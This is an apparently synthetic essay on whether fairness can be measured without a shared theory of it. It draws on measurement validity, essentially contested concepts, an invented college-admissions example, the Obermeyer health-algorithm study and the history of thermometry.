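# Can Fairness Be Measured Without Agreement on What Fairness Is?

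## What it means to measure fairness, and what people disagree about

People measure fairness when they use a number to judge whether a test, a risk score, an electoral map or a computer system treats people as it should. Psychologists proposed formulas for this in the 1960s, and courts, employers and software companies have since used others. Measuring fairness is hard because nobody can observe it directly and because people disagree about what it is.

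Suppose a college runs a one-year course for electricians. Fifty people from the north of the city and 50 from the south apply, and all take the same entrance test. The college admits 30 northerners and 15 southerners. The course director thinks this is fair because 80 per cent of those admitted from each half of the city finish the course, so passing the test indicates the same chance of finishing for both groups. A councillor from the south thinks it is unfair because the college turned away 40 per cent of the southerners who could have finished the course, compared with 20 per cent of such northerners.

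The director and the councillor can accept all of each other's figures and still disagree, because they differ over what a fair test has to do. More data would not help them. One view is that neither figure can be a correct or incorrect measure of fairness until people share a theory of fairness, an account they all accept of what fairness is and why it matters, because without one they have nothing to judge the measure against. Critics reply that practical measures work without a shared theory, and others think it is enough to negotiate a definition and write it down.

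### Constructs, measures and validity

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021) explain it for computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. A *construct* is something people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is a construct. A *measure*, or operationalisation, is the procedure or formula that turns a construct into something people can count or compute. The simplest measure of socioeconomic status is income.

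Even that measure rests on two assumptions. The first is that income can stand in for status, which is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns very little. The second is that income has been measured correctly. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch pointed out that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and could lose benefit as a result. The system could get income wrong because of where the window fell, even though nobody in that case disagreed about what income is.

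*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives similar results for similar inputs, including when repeated later. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, though teachers do not change that much in a year. *Validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the construct its makers intend. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong weight.

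Validity comes in degrees, and people argue for it from several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven, which look like this when income is the measure of status:

- Face validity: the results look plausible, as when a chief executive scores above a barista.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation.
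- Convergent validity: the results agree with those of other measures of status that have already stood up to checking.
- Discriminant validity: the results do not follow some other construct more closely than they should. A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related things that formed no part of the measure, such as what people buy.
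- Hypothesis validity: the results support what researchers have good reason to believe about status, for instance that people who have less of it tend to have worse health.
- Consequential validity: people can accept what happens when someone puts the measure to use.

Other specialists would draw up a different list. In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and Newton and Shaw (2015) devoted an article to the dispute, *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*. Consequential validity differs from the other six types because nobody can assess it without some view of which consequences are bad. Checking a measure therefore involves value judgments, even when the construct is as dry as income.

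Still, these checks can expose an unfair system without anyone first settling what fairness is. Many American health programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses have used models to choose whom to enrol. The programmes were for the patients with the greatest need for care, and the models used the cost of care to measure need. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs did not have comparable health. Patients with poor access to care have lower bills for the same illness, so the model missed people who were just as sick as those it selected. To find this fault, the researchers needed a clear statement of what the programmes were for, but not a theory of justice.

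### Four levels between an idea and a number

Things are less tidy when fairness is itself the construct. Adcock and Collier offer a way to locate the trouble. They separate four levels:

1. The background concept, which is everything that people mean by a word.
2. The systematised concept, the particular version that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition.
3. The instrument, meaning the procedure for scoring cases (Adcock and Collier say "indicators").
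4. The measurements, which are the scores that come out.

In the college's case the background concept is fairness, with all its meanings. The councillor has narrowed it to the systematised concept that people who could finish the course should have the same chance of a place wherever they live. The instrument is a count of how many such people the college rejected, and the measurements are 20 and 40 per cent.

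Adcock and Collier advise researchers to test a measure only against the systematised concept, and to treat disputes about the background concept as "an important but separate issue". There is little to dispute about a concept like *triangle*, but *democracy* leaves researchers a real choice. They should defend that choice with reasons tied to the purpose of their research, without claiming that the word itself rules out the alternatives. By this standard, the councillor's measure could be valid, and the director could accept that while still thinking it has little to do with fairness.

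Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same four levels to tests of generative AI systems. They see a democratic advantage in keeping the levels apart, because policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities can argue about a definition in plain words but can hardly argue with a classifier or a scoring rule. They also extend the validity checks to the systematised concept, asking whether it reflects the most salient aspects of the background concept. For fairness, this is much harder to establish than whether somebody counted properly, because the director and the councillor disagree about which aspects are salient.

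Jacobs and Wallach think that in most published debates about fairness formulas, the participants argue about mathematics when their disagreement is about values. One problem with this, in their view, is that the people a system affects most cannot follow the argument.

### Concepts that people never stop disputing

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that even a good definition would not settle disputes over some concepts, because their proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". The dispute at the upper level may be of this kind, or a good enough definition may resolve it.

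He explained the idea with an invented sport, something like skittles. Each team perfects its own style of bowling, with one relying on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points, no official judges and no end to the season. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, and every team's supporters believe that their own team does. The supporters have all watched the same game but weigh its parts differently, and nobody has a general principle for deciding whether the fast team has done better at speed than the straight team has at direction.

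Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. An essentially contested concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts in different orders without absurdity. It must be open, meaning that new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as achieving it. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the concept, and must understand something of their criteria. These five conditions define the type. Gallie added two more to exclude cases where people are using one word for two things. All sides must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, such as an admired early team whose play they are all trying to carry on, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

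Fairness was not among Gallie's examples. The closest was social justice, for which he saw only two rival descriptions in popular use. Under one, justice gives individuals what they merit, and under the other, it secures the necessities of a worthwhile life to everyone who co-operates in producing them. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, argued that justice and fairness are different concepts but that fairness is the fundamental idea in justice, so Gallie's example extends easily to fairness. Jacobs and Wallach extend it this way and call fairness an essentially contested construct.

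Most of Gallie's conditions seem to fit fairness, but the exemplar condition is doubtful. Gallie could point to a long tradition of revolts and reforms as the exemplar for democracy, but it is not obvious what the original exemplar of fairness would be. This doubt matters if Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, is right that the exemplar is the key to Gallie's theory and that other interpreters have played it down. Anyone who calls fairness essentially contested should be able to say what the people who dispute it have in common.

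The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a plausible answer in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books, though he was writing about the vague clauses of the American constitution and not about Gallie. He imagined a group of people who agree on many standard cases of unfairness and use them as benchmarks for harder cases. These people share a *concept* of unfairness. They may still have different theories of why the standard cases are unfair, and so disagree about the harder ones, in which case they hold different *conceptions*. Parents who tell their children to be fair are appealing to the concept. They leave the children to work out what fairness requires, and may learn from them that something they had always thought fair was not. The parents would be giving them a conception if they told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics.

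A legislature can appeal to the concept of fairness by requiring employers to hire fairly, or it can specify a ratio they must meet. But a formula has to specify what to count, so anyone who writes one adopts a particular conception of fairness, whether or not they notice.

Gallie doubted that a points system could work for his championship, but he did not conclude that argument was pointless. A brilliant display by the fast team may convert a wavering supporter and make the others take notice, and he thought both could be reasonable responses to the same evidence. The councillor's figures might similarly worry the director, even if the director still thinks that a fair test is one whose passes all mean the same.

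### One set of results, several measures

The measures in the best-known disputes are simple fractions that we can define using the college's results. For the example to work, we have to assume that someone knows how the rejected applicants would have done, though real colleges rarely find this out.

| | Would finish | Would drop out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, admitted | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| North, rejected | 6 | 14 | 20 |
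| South, admitted | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| South, rejected | 8 | 27 | 35 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the college wants to predict, in this case finishing the course. It is (24 + 6) / 50, or 60 per cent, in the north and (12 + 8) / 50, or 40 per cent, in the south.

*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, requires the college to admit the same share of each group. The college admitted 30 / 50 = 60 per cent of northerners and 15 / 50 = 30 per cent of southerners, so it falls well short. To meet the requirement as nearly as possible with the same 45 places, it would have to admit 22 people from one side of the city and 23 from the other.

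*Equal error rates* means that each kind of mistake is equally common in both groups. A false positive is an applicant the college admits who then drops out. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would drop out that the college admits: 6 / 20 = 30 per cent in the north and 3 / 30 = 10 per cent in the south. A false negative is an applicant the college rejects who would have finished. The false negative rate is the share of applicants who would finish that the college rejects: 6 / 30 = 20 per cent in the north and 8 / 20 = 40 per cent in the south, which is the councillor's complaint. Both gaps favour northerners, who are more likely to be admitted if they would drop out and less likely to be rejected if they would finish.

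*Predictive parity* requires that a positive prediction be correct equally often in each group. Of the students the college admitted, 24 of the 30 northerners and 12 of the 15 southerners finish, which is 80 per cent in both cases. This is the requirement the director has in mind, and the college meets it exactly.

The director and the councillor both start from the same 12 southerners who got in and finished. The director divides by the 15 southerners whom the college admitted, and the councillor by the 20 who could have finished. A college can use the director's fraction to judge how far to trust a pass, and a capable applicant can use the councillor's to judge the chance of being let in. Both calculations are correct, and a better test might not satisfy both people, because a test that makes both kinds of mistake generally cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base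 rates differ.

People can also dispute the base rates. Someone who favours equal selection rates may say that southerners drop out more because of bus fares or evening jobs, and that the college should not treat the gap as a fact about their ability. A base rate also depends on how people measure the outcome. Reoffending is harder to observe than finishing a course, so officials may count arrests instead, which misses crimes that led to no arrest and includes people the police arrested wrongly.

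All three requirements compare only groups. A southerner whom the college wrongly rejects is no better off because it wrongly rejects northerners at the same rate. Some computer scientists, including Dwork and colleagues, have proposed *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Jacobs and Wallach reply that similarity is itself a contested construct that someone has to measure. The table also doesn't show whether applicants could appeal, or whether the city owes the south something for years of worse schools. A person who thinks fairness is mainly about such things will find that all these fractions lack content validity.

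### Three things that agreement can mean

Whether measurement needs agreement depends on what the people involved have to agree on.

Suppose the director and the councillor come to agree on a theory that the college owes a place on a public course to everyone who can make use of one, and that rejecting a capable person is the worst wrong it can do. They can then use this theory to judge whether a proposed measure captures fairness, and apply it to situations neither has thought about, such as a second course or a third group of applicants.

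They might instead agree only on a stated definition. Both sign a document under which fairness, for this course, means equal false negative rates. The director signs because the council pays the bills, but still thinks it a poor account of fairness. They now have a stated theory, which is one that somebody has written down for a particular measure, whether or not everyone accepts it. If they reached it by bargaining or consultation, the result is a negotiated measure. Anyone can check whether the college's figures match the definition, but the document can't be used to show the director that the definition is right. Jacobs and Wallach report that in some traditions of measurement, people must share a single understanding of a construct before anyone can claim content validity, while in others they need only say which understanding they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach favor the more permissive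 view, for the practical reason that people want to measure contested things anyway.

Or the two might agree only on a rule or a verdict. Say the test paper leaked to a school in the north. Both want the results thrown out, the director because leaked answers predict nothing and the councillor because southerners lost places. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of people who all want to protect endangered species, some because they feel an obligation to nature, some because they care about ecological stability, and some because they hope for new medicines. According to *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), people who disagree about an abstraction usually move to something more particular. V. Bradley Lewis reports that the philosopher Jacques Maritain said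 much the same about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, explaining that people could agree on which rights to protect "provided no one asks us why".

Sunstein also describes people who agree on a general principle but disagree about what follows from it, as when they all favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The director and the councillor would be in that position if they agreed that the college must select fairly. They would share what Dworkin calls the concept of fairness, but that would not give them anything to compute.

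Sunstein thinks that agreement on outcomes and low-level rules has great virtues for judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with other philosophies. But such agreement limits what a measurement can establish. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without much of a theory of punishment or of risk. The police can then measure, correctly or incorrectly, whether a driver broke it. They have not measured whether 60 is a safe speed, and a more accurate radar gun would not settle a disagreement about that.

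## The argument that a measure of fairness needs a theory of fairness

Five steps lead to the view that people need a theory of fairness before they can measure it:

1. Nobody can observe fairness directly.
2. To judge a measure of fairness, people have to compare it with what it ought to capture.
3. They can't make that comparison by looking, so they need an account of what fairness is.
4. People hold conflicting accounts of fairness.
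5. Therefore nobody can judge a measure of fairness on behalf of everyone.

The councillor from the south, for example, judges the college's entrance test by comparing the shares of capable applicants it rejected from each half of the city. The councillor can't justify this comparison by checking the figures against the fairness of the test itself, and so has to explain what fairness requires, perhaps that a public college owes a place to anyone who could finish the course. The director doesn't accept this explanation, and so has no reason to accept the measure.

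People might conclude from this argument that no measure can count as right or wrong until they share a theory of fairness. They might instead draw the weaker conclusion that they only need to state a theory, so that anyone can check the measure against it.

The five steps support only the weak conclusion. Once the councillor has written the account down, the director can check whether false negative rates capture it, even while thinking the account is wrong. To reach the strong conclusion, we would have to add that a measure isn't valid for anyone unless it is valid for everyone. The best reason to add this is how people use fairness scores. A college that publishes one usually wants to assure rejected applicants that it treated them properly, and the score won't reassure an applicant who rejects the definition behind it. That is a reason to expect the score to persuade few people, or to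 doubt the college's right to impose it, but it doesn't show that the college failed to measure what it claimed to measure.

The fifth step also goes slightly too far, because people with conflicting accounts of fairness can still agree about a particular measure. Suppose the college proposed to measure fairness by counting letters of complaint. The director would object that complaints have nothing to do with whether a pass predicts success. The councillor would object that people who never expected a place don't write in. Both would reject the measure. They would probably find it easier to agree that a measure is bad than that one is good, since a measure that satisfied both of them would have to capture two different things at once.

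### A shared theory or a stated one

Jacobs and Wallach think fairness is inherently hard to measure because it is contested, but they don't conclude that measuring it requires agreement on what it is. They describe one tradition that requires a shared understanding of a contested construct and another that requires only a stated one. They adopt the second, less demanding rule as "more practical" for people who want to measure such constructs anyway. They don't argue that the stricter tradition is mistaken, and one of its supporters could reply that wanting to measure something doesn't show that it can be measured.

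Jacobs and Wallach have a better argument for requiring a statement at all: without one, people can't meaningfully compare two measures. It makes no sense to ask whether the director's figures or the councillor's are more accurate until each has said what the figures are supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach apply this to the dispute between individual fairness and group fairness, which is measured by formulas that compare groups. Such a formula necessarily lacks content validity as a measure of individual fairness, though it may still be a good measure of group fairness.

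Stating a theory of fairness can also show that no available formula measures it. The philosopher Richard Arneson has described four understandings of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach think that formulas comparing groups could measure at most one or two of them. A college that adopted one of the others would find that it had no formula to use.

Computer scientists sometimes assume a shared theory of fairness without arguing for it. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar people are, and Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best available approximation "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach object that this phrase hides the difficulty of deciding what makes people similar. They make the same complaint about Joseph and colleagues, who assumed an accurate way to infer a person's true quality for the task from their recorded features, which would make the college's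 entrance test unnecessary.

Even comparing groups requires more than one theory, because someone has to decide who belongs to which group. The college can use addresses, but race and gender are contested constructs too. Jacobs and Wallach warn against guessing them from other data when people haven't reported them.

### Measuring need by cost

The health-care algorithm that selected patients by their expected costs is a good test of how much people can do with a stated construct. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could study it closely because they had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes. Outside researchers rarely get all three for a commercial product. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools like it to about 200 million people a year.

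The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them.

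Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with the patient's actual health in the year it was meant to predict. They took health from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and summarised it as the number of chronic conditions a patient had. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, then Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average:

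average health of Black patients with score R = average health of white patients with score R

This property is called *calibration*, and the algorithm lacked it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 white patients had.

The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They went to the emergency department more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Even an algorithm that predicted every bill perfectly would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The trade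 publication Healthcare Dive reported that the bias fell by 84 per cent when the researchers simulated an algorithm that predicted health instead of cost.

This verdict may not have needed a theory of fairness. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that there were several definitions of algorithmic bias, including calibration and equal selection rates, and that an algorithm can't always satisfy all of them. They chose calibration because the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that the programme could manage them, and calibration for health was the check closest to that use. They made this choice without trying to work out which definition was the true one, and it didn't require a view about justice.

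Views about fairness did play a small part. Comparing patients by race rather than by their distance from the hospital reflects a judgment about which differences matter. The conclusion that it is wrong for the score to understate the needs of Black patients also relies on the idea that equally ill patients have an equal claim to help. Nearly everyone accepts that idea, though for different reasons. Some think it follows from equal respect, while others think extra help does the most good when it goes to the sickest people.

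The verdict would have been harder to reach if the hospital had stated a different goal. People also value these programmes for reducing costs. If the hospital had aimed to find its most expensive patients and lower their bills, predicting cost would have been sensible, and the same data would have shown no measurement error. A critic would then have had to argue that a hospital shouldn't distribute help this way. That argument requires a view about what hospitals owe sick people, which the hospital's managers might not have shared.

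The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Someone who thought a moderately ill patient would gain more from a nurse's attention than the sickest patients would could accept everything in the study and still want a different measure.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, argues that measurement in general depends on purpose in this way. The main opposing view, from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, is that an instrument is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the results. Validity would then be a fact that did not depend on anyone's theory. But this definition leaves open how much of the variation in the results the attribute has to cause. If it only has to cause some, the cost of care is a valid measure of need, since people's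 care generally costs more when they are sicker. If it has to cause all of it, hardly any instrument is valid. Larroulet Philippi points out that scores on even the best intelligence test would also depend on motivation, mood and ability to concentrate. Someone therefore has to decide which errors are tolerable, and that depends on what the results are for.

A supporter of Borsboom could reply that a measure may be valid even if nobody can know that it is. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the five-step argument, which is about how people could judge a measure. The causal definition also fits fairness awkwardly. A fever causes a thermometer to read high, but it would be odd to say that the unfairness of the entrance test causes the gap between 20 and 40 per cent. For the councillor, the gap is a large part of what makes the test unfair.

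### Operationalism

Operationalists reject the second step of the argument. They think a construct is whatever the procedure measures, so there is nothing further for the measure to capture. The physicist Percy Bridgman took this view of length in the 1920s, and the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests test.

Thermometers illustrate the idea. People once filled them with various liquids and marked each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but the instruments disagreed between those points. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. An operationalist would say that the three thermometers measure different quantities and that none of them is wrong.

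By the same reasoning, the director and the councillor are measuring two different things that share the name "fairness", and neither figure contradicts the other. This is a useful warning against assuming that two procedures measure the same thing because people use one word for both. But operationalism makes it impossible to criticise a measure. If need is whatever the health-care algorithm measured, then the patients with the highest scores were the neediest by definition, however ill the others were. Operationalism wouldn't help the college much either. To decide whether to change its test, the college would have to ask which of the two quantities it should care about, and the director and the councillor would still disagree about that.

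A conventionalist thinks that people may choose a standard. In the simplest version any thermometer will do, and in a more sophisticated one physicists should pick the thermometer that makes the laws of heat simplest. Fairness has no such laws, so a convention about it would need some other justification, for instance that it is easy to apply or suits the purpose of the course. Someone who writes down such a convention and defends it has accepted the weak conclusion in practice, even if they would rather not call it a theory.

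### Judging thermometers before anyone understood heat

Chang's history is a more serious challenge, because temperature around 1800 seems to meet every condition in the argument. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, but they couldn't observe a temperature of 50 degrees. To infer it from the height of a column of mercury, they needed to know how the height depended on temperature. To discover that, they needed to compare the heights with known temperatures, which they could get only from a thermometer. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Physicists also had conflicting theories of heat. The reasoning behind the strong conclusion implies that nobody should have been able to say that one thermometer was better than another.

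Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a more dependable standard from the steam above boiling water at a specified pressure.

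De Luc also tried to find out which liquid gave true readings in between. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and calculated the temperature the mixture should have. In a mixture that should have read 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree wherever it starts on the scale. John Dalton, whose theory of heat contradicted this assumption, expected mixtures to be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who had another theory, expected them to be cooler. Like the councillor, De Luc had a reasonable measure that depended on a theory his opponents rejected.

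In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way around the dispute by asking for less. He did not try to show that any thermometer was correct. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied something that shouldn't matter, a property he called *comparability*. For mercury he varied the glass, and the NYU notes reproduce his results:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
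|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

At high temperatures, two mercury thermometers could differ by more than six degrees because of the glass alone. Regnault then compared thermometers filled with air at different densities. In one comparison, the air was about 30 per cent denser in one thermometer than in the other, but their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

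The test required almost no theory. Regnault had to assume that an object has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same situation, at least one must be wrong, whatever heat turns out to be. Regnault even used mercury thermometers in his apparatus to correct for small amounts of air in its thin connecting tubes. This was acceptable because mercury was reliable enough at those temperatures and any error would have had little effect.

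Chang calls this sort of progress *epistemic iteration*. People begin with standards they have no final proof of, use them to make better ones, and then correct the original standards. Granados Mateo recounts how Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol to find the freezing point of mercury, and they all indicated about −40°C. None of the instruments was beyond doubt, but their agreement supported each of them. Theory was also part of this process. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, first defined an absolute scale of temperature using Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and then revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy.

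Regnault gave people who disagreed about heat a good reason to prefer one thermometer to another, which seems to refute the strong conclusion as a claim about measurement in general. He didn't need a stated theory of heat to do this, so the history also counts against the weak conclusion if someone applies that conclusion to every quantity.

It is less clear that anyone could do the same for fairness. Suppose two auditors separately calculate the college's false negative rates from the same records, and both get 20 and 40 per cent for the two halves of the city. Two more calculate the share of admitted students who finish, and both get 80 per cent for each half. Each measure passes Regnault's test, but they support opposite verdicts. Regnault was fortunate that mercury failed. The NYU notes mention that several types of thermometer might each have been comparable while disagreeing with the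 others, and his method would then have given no clear answer. Measures of fairness are in that situation, because people can usually calculate all of them consistently.

The principle of single value is also doubtful for fairness. Someone who thinks an entrance test can be fair in one respect and unfair in another has no reason to expect one number to describe its fairness, and needn't conclude that one of two conflicting figures is wrong.

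The comparison with temperature works better for fixed points. The director and the councillor agree that a leaked test is unfair, and they could probably agree on a case at the other end of the scale, such as a test that perfectly predicts who will finish and admits all of them. They disagree about the cases in between, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points. Agreement at the ends of the scale was enough to start work on temperature, but researchers then used other instruments and experiments to test the readings in the middle. It is harder to say whether anything could test a theory of fairness in a similar way, and a better comparison for that question is a construct that is itself partly a matter of values.

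### What validates a well-being questionnaire

Well-being is such a construct. Calling something part of a person's well-being implies that it is good for them, and philosophers disagree about what being good for someone involves. Psychologists measure well-being anyway, mostly with questionnaires, and have a developed procedure for deciding which questionnaires are valid.

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron 2016) sets out the logic of construct validation. Researchers start with a plausible idea of the construct and check that people's answers to the various questions are related in the way this idea predicts. They then check that the scores fit with other evidence, such as other questionnaires, people's behaviour and what their friends say about them. For the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire, a single underlying factor accounted for 66 per cent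 of the variation in answers. Among 53 elderly people from Illinois, the scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview, which is adequate by the standards of the field.

No single check is enough to validate the questionnaire. It is credible because many kinds of evidence fit together, just as independent witnesses are more believable when they tell the same story. Alexandrova and Haybron think this approach is defensible in principle, and compare it to Chang's account of temperature. If it works, researchers can judge a measure of a contested construct without first establishing which theory of the construct is true.

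They complain that in practice the procedure is "theory avoidant", meaning that psychologists attend to the statistics and neglect the question of what makes well-being matter. Without an answer to that question, the statistics can't separate good measures from bad ones. Almost everything people care about has some correlation with almost everything else, so very different questionnaires can all look plausible. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole follow material prosperity quite closely. Their reports of recent moods more closely follow other things, such as whether others treated them with respect the day before and whether they have friends to count on. Some researchers concluded that life evaluations are the better measure because they respond more to people's circumstances. But someone who thinks that well-being consists of pleasant experience could conclude from the same results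 that circumstances like income matter less than people suppose.

Psychologists can also end up measuring the wrong thing. The Positive and Negative Affect Scale, or PANAS, is a popular 20-item questionnaire about mood. Its designers began with a long list of English words for moods and used statistics to remove those that added little information. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness, anxiety or stress. Alexandrova and Haybron compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

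The same thing can easily happen with fairness. The college can calculate the director's figure from its own records, because it knows which of its students finished. It has no such records for the councillor's figure, which depends on the applicants it rejected. A college that used whichever measure it could calculate most reliably would adopt the director's conception of fairness without anyone having argued for it.

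Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers should also discuss *normative validity*, meaning how far a measure respects what is important about the construct. Because philosophers disagree about what is important, they ask only that it should count against a questionnaire if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what it measures. Applied to fairness, this is a sensible addition to the weak conclusion. Someone could define a test as fair if it admits equal numbers of people with odd and even house numbers, and then measure this without error. They would have a stated theory, but normative validity would rule it out because it gives nobody a reason to care about the result. The director's and the councillor's measures both pass easily, because serious people have defended the ideas behind each, so normative validity can't be used to choose between reasonable definitions like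 these.

### Whether data can change a theory of fairness

The search for coherence tests a theory only if researchers are prepared to revise it. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, point out that researchers who validate a questionnaire are also testing the theory behind it. When the results don't fit, they may change the questions, distrust the data or revise the theory. They needn't revise the theory on any particular occasion, but if they would never revise it, good results are no evidence that it is right, because bad results would not have counted against it.

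They illustrate this with two imaginary questionnaires for university students. The first is based on the theory that students do well when they develop their talents. Its designers expect high scorers to spend a lot of time with friends, but they spend less than other students do. The second is based on the theory that well-being is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, and its scores fit much better with students' social lives and satisfaction. By the normal logic of validation, this is evidence that well-being consists of pleasant feelings.

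Many philosophers would find that conclusion absurd. Lange and Grünbaum call them *methodological non-naturalists*, meaning that they think people should decide what well-being is by reflection and counterexample, and that survey data can't justify changing the answer. A *methodological naturalist* thinks that strong enough data can. Validation can't remove a non-naturalist's doubt that questionnaires measure well-being, because it depends on letting data change the answer, which the non-naturalist rejects. The philosopher Fred Feldman, for example, believes that even a technically perfect life-satisfaction survey would measure the wrong thing.

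One possible compromise is to protect the grand theories and let data revise more modest ones, such as a theory of well-being for children or for cancer patients. Alexandrova has proposed a similar division in other work. Lange and Grünbaum doubt that it would satisfy a non-naturalist, who would expect a theory for children to follow from the right theory for everyone. They see an uncomfortable choice between letting data revise our theories of well-being, which seems to neglect that well-being is a matter of value, and losing the main scientific answer to people who doubt that anyone can measure it.

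The same choice arises for fairness, probably in a sharper form. Some parts of a theory of fairness are beliefs about facts, so they are clearly open to revision by data. Suppose a resident supports equal selection rates because they believe bus fares are the only reason southerners drop out. If the city made the buses free and the gap stayed the same, the resident would have a good reason to reconsider. Data can also show that a policy has unexpected effects, and people who care about those effects may change their minds about it.

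It is much harder to think of data that should change the central commitments. Suppose a survey found that applicants were most content at colleges with predictive parity, and that equal error rates made no difference to them. The director might welcome this as support. The councillor could reply that people are often content with unfair treatment, especially when they can't find out that they would have finished the course. This is the non-naturalist's reply that the survey measured something other than fairness. It doesn't seem dogmatic here, since most people would say something similar about a population that had learned to put up with discrimination.

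People do revise their theories of fairness, but mostly in response to judgments about cases. If a theory implied that the leaked test was fair, that would be a strong reason to doubt the theory, and the director and the councillor would both agree. Judgments about cases can therefore partly test a theory of fairness, as experimental results test a theory of heat. But a person's theory of fairness influences their judgments, whereas Regnault's two air thermometers agreed regardless of which theory of heat his opponents held. The people who most need an independent check are also the ones who disagree about the cases in the middle.

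Experience with a measure might still bring people closer to agreement. If the college used equal error rates for ten years, its staff and applicants would see what happened to the students it admitted, and some would probably notice kinds of unfairness that neither the director nor the councillor had thought of. They could then change the measure and try again, which would be a loose version of Chang's epistemic iteration. But their judgments might not converge, and each side might mainly learn to state its position more precisely.

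## College admission tests, 1966 to 1976: many definitions and no agreement

Between 1966 and 1976, American testing researchers proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness but did not agree on one. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted the work. It prohibited racial discrimination by universities that took federal money and by larger employers. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), people soon asked whether admission and employment tests discriminated in ways the law prohibited, and researchers began looking for a mathematical answer.

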